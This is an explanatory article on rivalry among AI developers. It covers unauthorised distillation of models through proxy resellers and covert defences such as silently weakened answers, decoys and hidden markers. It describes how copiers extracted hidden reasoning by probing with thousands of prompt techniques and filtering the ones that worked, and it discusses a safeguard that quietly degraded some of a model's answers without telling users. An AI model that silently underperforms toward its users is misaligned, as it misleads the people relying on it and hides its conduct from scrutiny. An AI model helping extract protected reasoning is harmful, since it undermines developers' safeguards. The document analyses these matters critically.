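# How competition among AI developers leads to covert defences against one another

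## What AI developers protect and how rivals can take it

AI developers are companies that train advanced AI models and usually sell access to them. They compete closely, and several suspect rivals of copying their models, stealing their secrets or spying on them. Some have responded with covert defences, which are protective measures that they did not announce or that the people affected could not see. A developer might give a suspected copier worse answers without saying so, plant false material in a model's outputs to spoil a copy, or hide a signal in its software that identifies certain users. Most known cases became public in 2026.

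### Models and access to them

A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes the probability of every possible next token. The model's weights, often many billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights, first on a very large body of text and then on more carefully selected material, such as worked solutions to hard problems. Anyone with the weights of a finished model can run it.

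The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request, called a prompt, over the internet to the model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. The customer pays for input and output tokens. A system prompt is standing instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's words. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while working through a task, before its final answer. Many American developers hide this trace.

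A classifier is a program that sorts requests, for example into ordinary use and suspected copying. The developer can then handle each request according to its label. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sorts some requests openly. It tells customers on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models.

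### Three routes of loss

Theft of the weights is the most complete loss, because the thief gets the full-strength model, can run it out of the developer's sight, and can train it further to remove its refusals. But the thief also needs the hardware to run it. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, points out that running a leading system is very expensive, so far fewer groups could operate one than could download it. The weights also come without the training data or methods, so a thief cannot readily use them to build the next model, and the stolen one soon becomes outdated when developers release new models every few months.

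Rivals can learn a developer's trade secrets from employees who change jobs, files those employees take with them, careless talk, or spies. These secrets include which data to use and how to clean it, which training methods work, and which expensive experiments failed. A rival that learns them avoids repeating the failures, but it doesn't get the model itself and still needs the chips, data and staff to apply the methods.

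The developers with the most computing power have the most to lose to rivals. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (rules that predict how models improve with more data and computing power). Trailing developers can try to replicate such innovations or hire people who know them, but hiring is harder for those that pay less. Epoch AI estimates that early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice that at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

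A rival can copy a model's skills by putting questions to it and training its own model on the answers, without a break-in or an insider. American developers have spent heavily on guarding their weights, but this method bypasses those protections entirely, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The rival gains selected skills but not the weights or the original model's full range of abilities, and it needs a model of its own and the computing power to train it. The copy also tends to lose the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, warns that models trained this way can keep strong coding abilities while learning little, if any, of the original's safety training.

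### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post that accuses three Chinese developers of copying Claude, calls the method widely used and legitimate. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models with public weights, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom versions of its models. These are all examples of authorised distillation. Distilling a rival's model against its terms of use is unauthorised distillation, which companies also call "illicit" or "adversarial" distillation, or a "distillation attack".

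The owner of a teacher model has better material for training a student than an outsider does. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, the owner can use the teacher's internal activity or the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token. The outsider usually has only the text the teacher returns.

1. The copier collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems.
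2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, with the reasoning trace if it can extract one, and throws out the bad ones.
3. It trains the student to make the recorded answers likely.

The third step has an exact form. Write x for a prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the teacher's recorded answer. The student, with weights θ, gives each of those tokens a probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The training loss for that answer is the negative log-probability of the whole:

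L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | x; θ) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁; θ)]

If the student gave a recorded token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The training program calculates which small changes to the weights would lower the average loss over a batch of answers, makes those changes, and repeats this over the whole collection. The student's answers gradually become more like the teacher's, including in their habits of phrasing. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, gives this as the reason some Chinese models' answers identify them as Claude.

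AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 model to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. The researchers cautioned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

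Copiers can also use a teacher model to grade a student model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. It takes a capable judge to tell whether a large piece of software still works after a rewrite, and CNAS lists using American models for such grading as a form of unauthorised distillation. The student then learns from scores on its own attempts, and the loss above does not apply.

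The answers themselves are cheap. A copier might want one million exchanges, which is Lambert's order of magnitude for the data sets in this kind of training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives a range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For illustration, this example assumes that a fifth of the tokens are input and the rest output, and that the copier pays the full list price. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50.

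| Tokens per exchange | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $336,000 | $420,000 |
| 25,000 | $840,000 | $1,050,000 |

At the shorter length, the copier buys 2 billion input tokens for $16,000 and 8 billion output tokens for $320,000 at Anthropic's prices. A discount or a different mix of input and output would change the total, which also excludes the copier's spending on its own training, staff and failed attempts. Still, CNAS estimates that a leading developer's training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

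### Rivals as customers

A developer cannot simply keep competitors away from its product, because many of them are paying customers or business partners. Their engineers have ordinary reasons to use a rival's model, such as writing code or comparing it with their own models. Google, for example, trains Gemini but also sells access to Anthropic's competing Claude models through its cloud business.

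The contracts therefore restrict what customers do with the service. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using it to build a competing product, to train competing models, or to resell access without approval. OpenAI's services agreement forbids using output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* named two exceptions, for data-sorting models that the customer kept to itself and for adapted versions of OpenAI's own models. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer owns the answers it receives but may not use them to train a competing model, so a customer who does is first of all in breach of contract. Anthropic may then suspend the account, but must make reasonable efforts to give written notice.

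Regional bans go further and shut out whole groups of customers. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, but some companies had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organisations anywhere in the world that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025). OpenAI does not make ChatGPT available in China either.

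Proxy services, or "transfer stations", get round these bans by reselling access to a model and hiding who is asking. The operator gathers many accounts registered abroad and loads their access keys into freely available software that spreads requests among them. A customer pays in yuan and sends its prompt to the operator's server, often in Hong Kong or Singapore, which forwards the prompt under one of the accounts and returns the answer. The developer sees a foreign account and address, and if it bans that account, the operator's software uses another. CNAS reports that one reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Anthropic found a single network running more than 20,000 false accounts at once.

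Resellers advertise openly on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram, according to *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026). In one Beijing office building, six of roughly 30 tenants were in this business, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The trade's full size is unclear. The title of Markovic (2026), *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives one figure, but Markovic also gives a figure of over 10,800 servers. Many resellers undercut the official price. They exploit free trials, route requests through companies' unprotected support bots, and sometimes pay with stolen credit cards, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised an investigation of the market.

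Proxy services carry ordinary requests for code or translation alongside requests meant to copy a model, often through the same accounts. A covert defence aimed at copiers can therefore also affect people who only want a chatbot that they cannot buy in their own country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three such services and found signs that some of the models they sold were not the ones advertised, so a copier who buys through a proxy may be training on the outputs of the wrong model.

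Sources disagree about whether any of this breaks the law. Reuters notes in the AsiaOne story that distillation as such is not illegal, though American officials have warned their Chinese counterparts that some of the collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban* relays a report that the workarounds breach Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. CNAS thinks that false credentials may amount to wire fraud and unauthorised computer access under American law. These last two views partly concern different acts, since a company can reach a model through a foreign subsidiary without a stolen card or a false name.

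### What is at stake

A developer earns back the cost of a model mostly while that model is ahead of the competition. That cost is rising, and CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A competitor that acquires some of the same capabilities for a fraction of the price shortens the time the leader has to charge for them.

Export controls also make distillation a political issue. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it announced further restrictions. Distillation eases the resulting chip shortage because the teacher model does its heavy computation on someone else's hardware. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one costly query many times. Training the student model still requires chips, so Anthropic, which has long supported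 the controls, argues that copying makes them more necessary. It also argues that observers who are unaware of the copying wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed.

That argument depends on how much of the progress comes from copying, which nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. CNAS, which wants sanctions against the copiers, concedes that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, and that outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* is sceptical and argues that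 permanently blocking distillation would set some developers back temporarily. Independent developers would suffer most, and big technology companies with plenty of their own data would suffer less.

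## What makes a defence covert, and why a developer would hide it

Most companies keep parts of their security secret, and customers rarely object. Three questions separate a covert defence from that ordinary secrecy:

1. Existence: has the developer disclosed that the measure exists?
2. Method: has the developer disclosed how it works?
3. Notice: does the affected person learn that the measure is acting on them?

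A defence is covert if the developer doesn't disclose that it exists or doesn't tell the people affected when it is used. Keeping the method secret does not by itself make a defence covert. For example, a developer that keeps its passwords and detection thresholds secret, but tells a customer when it blocks a request, is following ordinary security practice.

Covert defences overlap with some other practices but differ from all of them. In an open refusal, the developer declines a request and says so, as Anthropic does with many biology questions. Deception means causing a false belief. A decoy depends on deception, since the copier has to take false material for real, but a developer can also hide a measure by keeping quiet about it. Sabotage means spoiling someone's work, whether secretly or openly. Critics used the phrase "secret sabotage" for a safeguard that silently weakened some of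 Claude Fable 5's answers about building advanced models (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Surveillance means gathering information about people, and a company can announce that it does so. A hidden marker is both surveillance and a covert defence, but it isn't sabotage because it spoils nothing.

| Measure | Existence disclosed? | Method disclosed? | Notice given? | Covert? |
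|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's secret fraud rules, with a message to the customer when it blocks a payment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A model whose developer openly withholds its reasoning | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| A measure described in a system card but invisible in use | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| An undisclosed decoy | No | No | No | Yes |
| An undisclosed marker | No | No | No | Yes |

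The bank's defence is overt because the bank sends a message. If it quietly delayed the payment instead, the same rules would become a covert defence. Likewise, a developer can use the same classifier either to trigger a notice or to change an answer silently.

Withholding a model's reasoning is an open defence as long as users know that something is missing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its models, says that Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, partly to make stolen transcripts less useful for training.

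A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in Fable 5's 319-page system card stating that the safeguard would not be visible to the user. Customers who read such a passage learn that the developer weakens some answers, but not whether it has weakened theirs. Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the model had become untrustworthy for that work. A developer that announced it used decoys, without saying where, would create the same doubt, and its decoys would still be covert.

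### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic made the argument for hiding most directly while apologising for having done it. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the statement. People can probe a visible safeguard, the company explained, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A developer can aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false positives (innocent requests that a classifier wrongly flags). Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off and made the safeguard visible. The reasoning has four steps:

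1. Attackers who can see a block learn which attempts fail and which succeed.
2. They can change their approach cheaply and try again.
3. A safeguard that gives no sign of acting therefore keeps working for longer.
4. Because attackers do not search for its edges, the developer can aim it at fewer requests and affect fewer innocent people.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), a draft by a law professor and former White House privacy official, compares two hidden defences. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but this reveals where it is, and the next one walks round it. A hidden camera can record many trespassers without any of them learning where it is. Swire infers that secrecy protects best against a first attack, and worst where attackers can easily try again and share what they learn. A developer that uses a silent safeguard wants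 it to stop attackers, like the pit, and stay hidden afterwards, like the camera.

There is good evidence that attackers adapt easily. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 false accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The same report describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild the malware until they no longer did. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes how Facebook met the problem earlier with spam and phishing. Its model has four phases: attack, detection, defence and mutation. The attack stops working during the defence phase, but *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* explains that the attacker may eventually notice this and begin to work around the defence. The defender therefore benefits from anything that makes the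 attacker slower to notice.

The claim that a hidden block can be narrower follows from the same delay. Copiers who see a block will reword their requests until one gets through, so the classifier also has to cover the rewordings, many of which resemble innocent questions. If copiers don't know about the block, they have no reason to reword, and the classifier needs to cover only the plain requests. According to Goldman, when Anthropic made its Fable 5 safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. That fits the argument, although the company gave no figures.

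### What attackers learn by probing

Anthropic describes one developer that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

Anthropic gives no success rate, so suppose that one technique in a thousand works and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. Write p for the chance that a technique works and n for the number of trials:

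Expected successes = np = 12,000 × 0.001 = 12

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999994

About 3,000 trials would already give a 95% chance of at least one success.

The attacker benefits from reusing a technique that worked. If it keeps working, a million further requests will produce about a million usable answers. An attacker who cannot tell success from failure has to spread those requests over all 12,000 techniques, and will get about 1,000 usable answers mixed with 999,000 spoiled ones.

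Real attackers usually fall between these extremes because they can check answers to some extent. They can run the code they receive, ask questions whose answers they already know, or compare the output with another model's. Suppose a check passes 90% of good answers and 10% of spoiled ones, and the attacker retests only the techniques that passed the previous round.

| Round | Techniques tested | Working ones that pass | Failed ones that pass | Share that work |
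|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 10.8 | 1,198.8 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1,210 | 9.7 | 119.9 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 130 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 42% |
| 4 | 21 | 7.9 | 1.2 | 87% |

After four rounds, the attacker has about nine techniques, about eight of which work. This takes roughly 13,360 requests in total, only 11% more than if every result had been visible. Hiding the outcome therefore gives lasting protection only when spoiled answers pass nearly every check that good answers pass.

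The model leaves out other things that favour the developer. Variations on a single trick tend to fail together, so 12,000 requests may amount to far fewer independent trials. A burst of so many strange requests is also conspicuous, and the developer may ban the accounts or close the gap before the attacker can exploit it. Nobody knows these quantities well. Replying to a critique on security specialist Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. Swire thought surveillance was the one clear case for keeping methods secret.

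### Kerckhoffs's principle and leaks

The best-known objection to hidden defences comes from military codes. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote in 1883 that a cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. By this standard a hidden defence is badly designed, because it loses much of its value once attackers know about it. The developer then has to replace the design, which takes longer than changing a key.

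Leaks make this worse because, as Swire points out, one outsider who finds a way round a hidden barrier, or one employee who reveals it, may be enough to inform everyone. The developer can then be worse off than if it had built a visible safeguard, because it relied on secrecy and built a narrower, less robust one. Anthropic writes that security through obscurity is "no longer viable" now that attackers have AI to help them. The remark is about unusual computer systems rather than classifiers, but AI can also generate and score probes against a classifier.

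Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give the objection a mathematical basis. In their model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. An open system costs nothing to examine and a closed one costs something. Honest hackers report what they find so that the owner can repair it, while malicious ones exploit it and tend to gain more. If n hackers choose the same system, hacker i finds the flaw first with probability

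pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(sₙ)]

where s is a hacker's skill and w is a weight that rises with skill. Suppose that examining a closed system takes $10,000 of effort, and that a flaw is worth $5,000 to an honest hacker and $100,000 to a criminal. The honest hacker stays away even if certain to find it. The criminal expects $20,000 from a one-in-five chance, and goes looking. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, malicious ones are likelier to be first into a closed system than into an open one. The result holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no hacker would gain by choosing differently.

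The proof concerns flaws that an honest finder can report and an owner can fix, so it does not show that copiers will defeat a silent safeguard sooner than a visible one. It applies better to a safeguard's mistakes, because honest researchers might report that a developer is weakening answers it should leave alone. But those researchers have the least to gain from a costly search for hidden interference.

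Defenders of secrecy reply that Kerckhoffs's principle forbids relying on secrecy, not adding it to sound protection. Hall, Mundahl and Park favour transparency in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), but accept that hiding how a well-built system works may make it harder to attack. They also note that, unlike ordinary security systems, many AI systems optimise a numerical score, and people who know the score can game it. A copier who knew exactly how a classifier scored requests could likewise write requests that score as innocent.

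*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) rejects Kerckhoffs's principle more fundamentally. Under that principle, each side knows what kind of opponent it faces and lacks only some secret data, such as a key. The paper instead treats security as a game in which neither side fully knows the other's methods, so a defender can improve its odds by studying the attacker and hiding information about itself. The argument rests on a toy model, and the paper concedes that such practices remain socially questionable.

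A hidden safeguard may be useful even if attackers are sure to discover it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks happen sooner without changing their total volume. This suggests that secrecy mainly delays attacks, but even a short delay can cover much of a model's commercial life.

### Mistaken targets and accountability

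Defenders often cannot tell whom they are harming. Swire warned that someone who strikes back at an attacking computer may damage an innocent machine that the attacker has hijacked. Proxy services create the same danger when they use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, sent through 5,380 false accounts. If Anthropic had silently weakened its answers to those accounts, it would have harmed people who thought they were using Kimi.

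Users who don't know that an answer has been weakened may rely on it, whereas after a visible refusal they could object, rephrase the request or use another model. The developer also loses a source of corrections. On the day Fable 5 came out, users were already posting examples of its visible biology and cybersecurity filters, which Interconnects thought quite sensitive. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Users could not have collected such examples for the silent safeguard because they would not have known it had affected them. This makes it hard to test the claim that hidden measures affect fewer innocent people.

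Secrecy also makes it harder to judge a developer's motives. Swire expects companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and argues that openness puts pressure on owners to fix faults and obey the law. An AI developer that decides whose requests are too dangerous to answer may also profit from holding those people back. Interconnects complained that the Fable 5 safeguard looked far more like protection of a competitive position than a safety measure. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to withhold help from rivals building advanced models, even for competitive reasons, but considers the silent version of the policy a serious mistake.

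Disagreement is sharpest over whether to notify the users a safeguard flags. A developer can meet part of the demand for accountability by admitting that a safeguard exists while keeping its method secret, as a bank does. But it often cannot notify a wrongly flagged customer without also notifying the copiers it flagged correctly. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of a later article by Swire, proposes weighing how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it improves the defence. Notifying flagged users does both, since copiers learn what to avoid and customers can report mistakes.

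Swire's draft offers a partial solution. A defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones at unpredictable times, which makes knowledge from the last attack useless. A developer could similarly keep its refusals visible and often change the rules behind them. Copiers would have to probe again after each change, but the developer would have to keep building and testing new rules, each with its own false positives.

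## How developers decide that a rival is copying them

Before a developer can secretly weaken its answers to a copier, it has to find the copier. Security specialists call this attribution: working out which organisation is behind an activity. To accuse a rival of unauthorised distillation, the developer needs to establish four things:

1. The requests serve to collect training material.
2. Accounts that look separate belong to one operation.
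3. The operation works for a particular company.
4. The company trained a model on the answers.

The developer's own records hold most of the evidence for the first two. Evidence for the third often depends on a mistake by the rival, because the training takes place on the rival's machines, where the developer normally cannot look.

### Clues in the requests and accounts

Developers first look at what the requests contain. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic gives a typical example, a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt once, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

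Prompts that ask for reasoning are stronger evidence of copying. Anthropic found that accounts it attributes to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, Alibaba's operation added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Few ordinary customers need millions of explanations in a format that software can easily extract and store. But a company that tests Claude on a large set of standard problems also sends repetitive prompts in bulk. A university group collecting training data can send the same kind of prompts as a commercial rival, so prompts that suggest someone is copying Claude seldom show who it is.

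Developers use payment and network data to link accounts to one another. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical, synchronised patterns. Anthropic interprets this as an attempt to spread the work across accounts so that it went faster and was harder to detect. A shared card or internet address is good evidence of a common operator, but that operator may be a proxy service with several clients. Some of the false accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Chinese companies also go through several cloud providers and resellers whose systems automatically jumble user metadata, such as where a request came from, according to AFCEA, a military communications and intelligence association, in its summary of an American government advisory.

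Copiers can also avoid notice by sending few requests from each account. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. At its peak, the Alibaba operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 each. A simple limit on requests per account might catch the second operation but would miss the first.

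Timing can connect a campaign to a company's plans. Anthropic compared the traffic it attributes to MiniMax with that company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. But ordinary customers of a reseller might switch just as fast. A match with a launch date is also weaker evidence than it seems, because developers release models so often. If a company launches one every three months, a burst of requests at a random time has a one-in-three chance of falling in the month before a launch. Anthropic's case against MiniMax is stronger because it detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model in question.

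The most direct way to link copying to a company is to match the traffic to its employees. Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees and traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, but it has not published the metadata. A match shows either that someone at the company used Claude or that someone else used an employee's details. Rivals' engineers are often ordinary customers, so a match is evidence of copying only if it comes from the copying traffic itself.

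Copiers sometimes reveal more by asking the model they are copying to help with the work. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, according to Anthropic. Sessions like these could contain code, file names and plans, from which Anthropic could learn what happened to Claude's answers afterwards. Anthropic may have found out this way about some of what took place on other companies' machines. For example, it says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning, but doesn't explain how it knows.

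Several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose that a developer has ten equally likely suspects, so that the odds on any one of them are 1 to 9. A clue that is ten times likelier to appear if that company is responsible multiplies the odds by ten:

Odds after one clue = (1/9) × 10 = 10/9, a probability of about 53%

Odds after two independent clues = (1/9) × 10 × 10 = 100/9, a probability of about 92%

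If both clues, such as a shared card and a shared address, come from the same proxy service, the second adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 53%. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions and that industry partners confirmed some of them. It gives no probabilities, and outsiders cannot tell how much its clues overlap.

### The developers' accusations

Public accusations began with DeepSeek. In January 2025, after the company released its R1 model, OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had trained the model on ChatGPT's answers. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The memo also mentioned other Chinese developers and university laboratories. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal,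 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically.

Google reported in the same month that one campaign had sent Gemini 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security. Anthropic followed on 23 February, reporting more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 false accounts in all.

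In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column gives daily averages. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are based on the assumption that the activity lasted from the start of May to the end of July.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
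|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot has the second-largest total of exchanges, but DeepSeek had more than three times as many per day during the period Anthropic counted. The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples, because Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with research on model design.

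Anthropic gives no totals for the other two companies. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so part of its copying would never show up as suspicious traffic. MiniMax, in Anthropic's account, set up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to its owner. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the service exists to harvest conversations, which is plausible, but a reseller might also choose those models because customers in China cannot buy them directly.

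OpenAI made its next accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. This claim is narrower than Anthropic's but harder to check because, as Johnson points out, OpenAI cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". Publishing the clues would help copiers, much as a visible block does.

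### Users whose questions went to Claude

The most serious charges in Anthropic's September report concern the accused companies' own customers. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of forwarding requests to Claude from people who thought they were using Kimi, and DeepSeek of doing the same to selected users. DeepSeek's system allegedly checked incoming requests for signs of certain programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, then tagged the people using them and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. The customer received Claude's answer, and DeepSeek could keep the exchange for training.

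Xiaomi, by contrast, allegedly answered customers with its own MiMo models and later replayed the saved conversations through Claude to generate training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of one model to attract conversations worth replaying. Its evidence is that most of the copying began as the trial was ending. Companies also run free trials to win customers, so this is among the weaker inferences in the report.

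The forwarded material included names, email addresses and working passwords. One engineer exposed internal code from several large Chinese companies, and another user's request contained live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic thinks the practice probably broke privacy laws and the companies' own terms. The disclosure also shows how closely a developer may examine requests when it looks for copiers. Anthropic could describe a suspected military user's surveillance footage only because it had the conversation, which the user had never knowingly sent to an American company.

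Forwarding also complicates attribution. Innocent customers write the forwarded requests, so the text can look ordinary. The signs of copying are in how the requests arrive and in any instruction the forwarder has added.

### Washington's charges and the replies

The American government took up the developers' complaint in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*). A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*), the same three companies that Anthropic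 had named in February. The government may have had its own intelligence, but if the cable relied on Anthropic's findings, it does not independently confirm them.

On 22 July Kratsios claimed more specifically that Moonshot had built its new Kimi K3 model partly on the outputs of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Several AI specialists called the charge "political" and "reckless", and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

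Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 dates from 9 June, which would make the gap about five weeks. Either period is short for building a large model from scratch, but a company can add a final round of training on copied answers to a nearly finished model, so the timing does not rule out copying.

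Anthropic's own report offers little support for the White House's claim about K3. It describes campaigns against the Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it mentions was by Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic chose which cases to include and might have left something out. Still, the published evidence that Moonshot copied Claude is much stronger than the published evidence that K3 came from Fable.

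The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the broadest official accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The models come from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, so the alleged victims include Google and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most vocal accusers. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the agencies as writing that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, which is a stronger claim than the developers had made.

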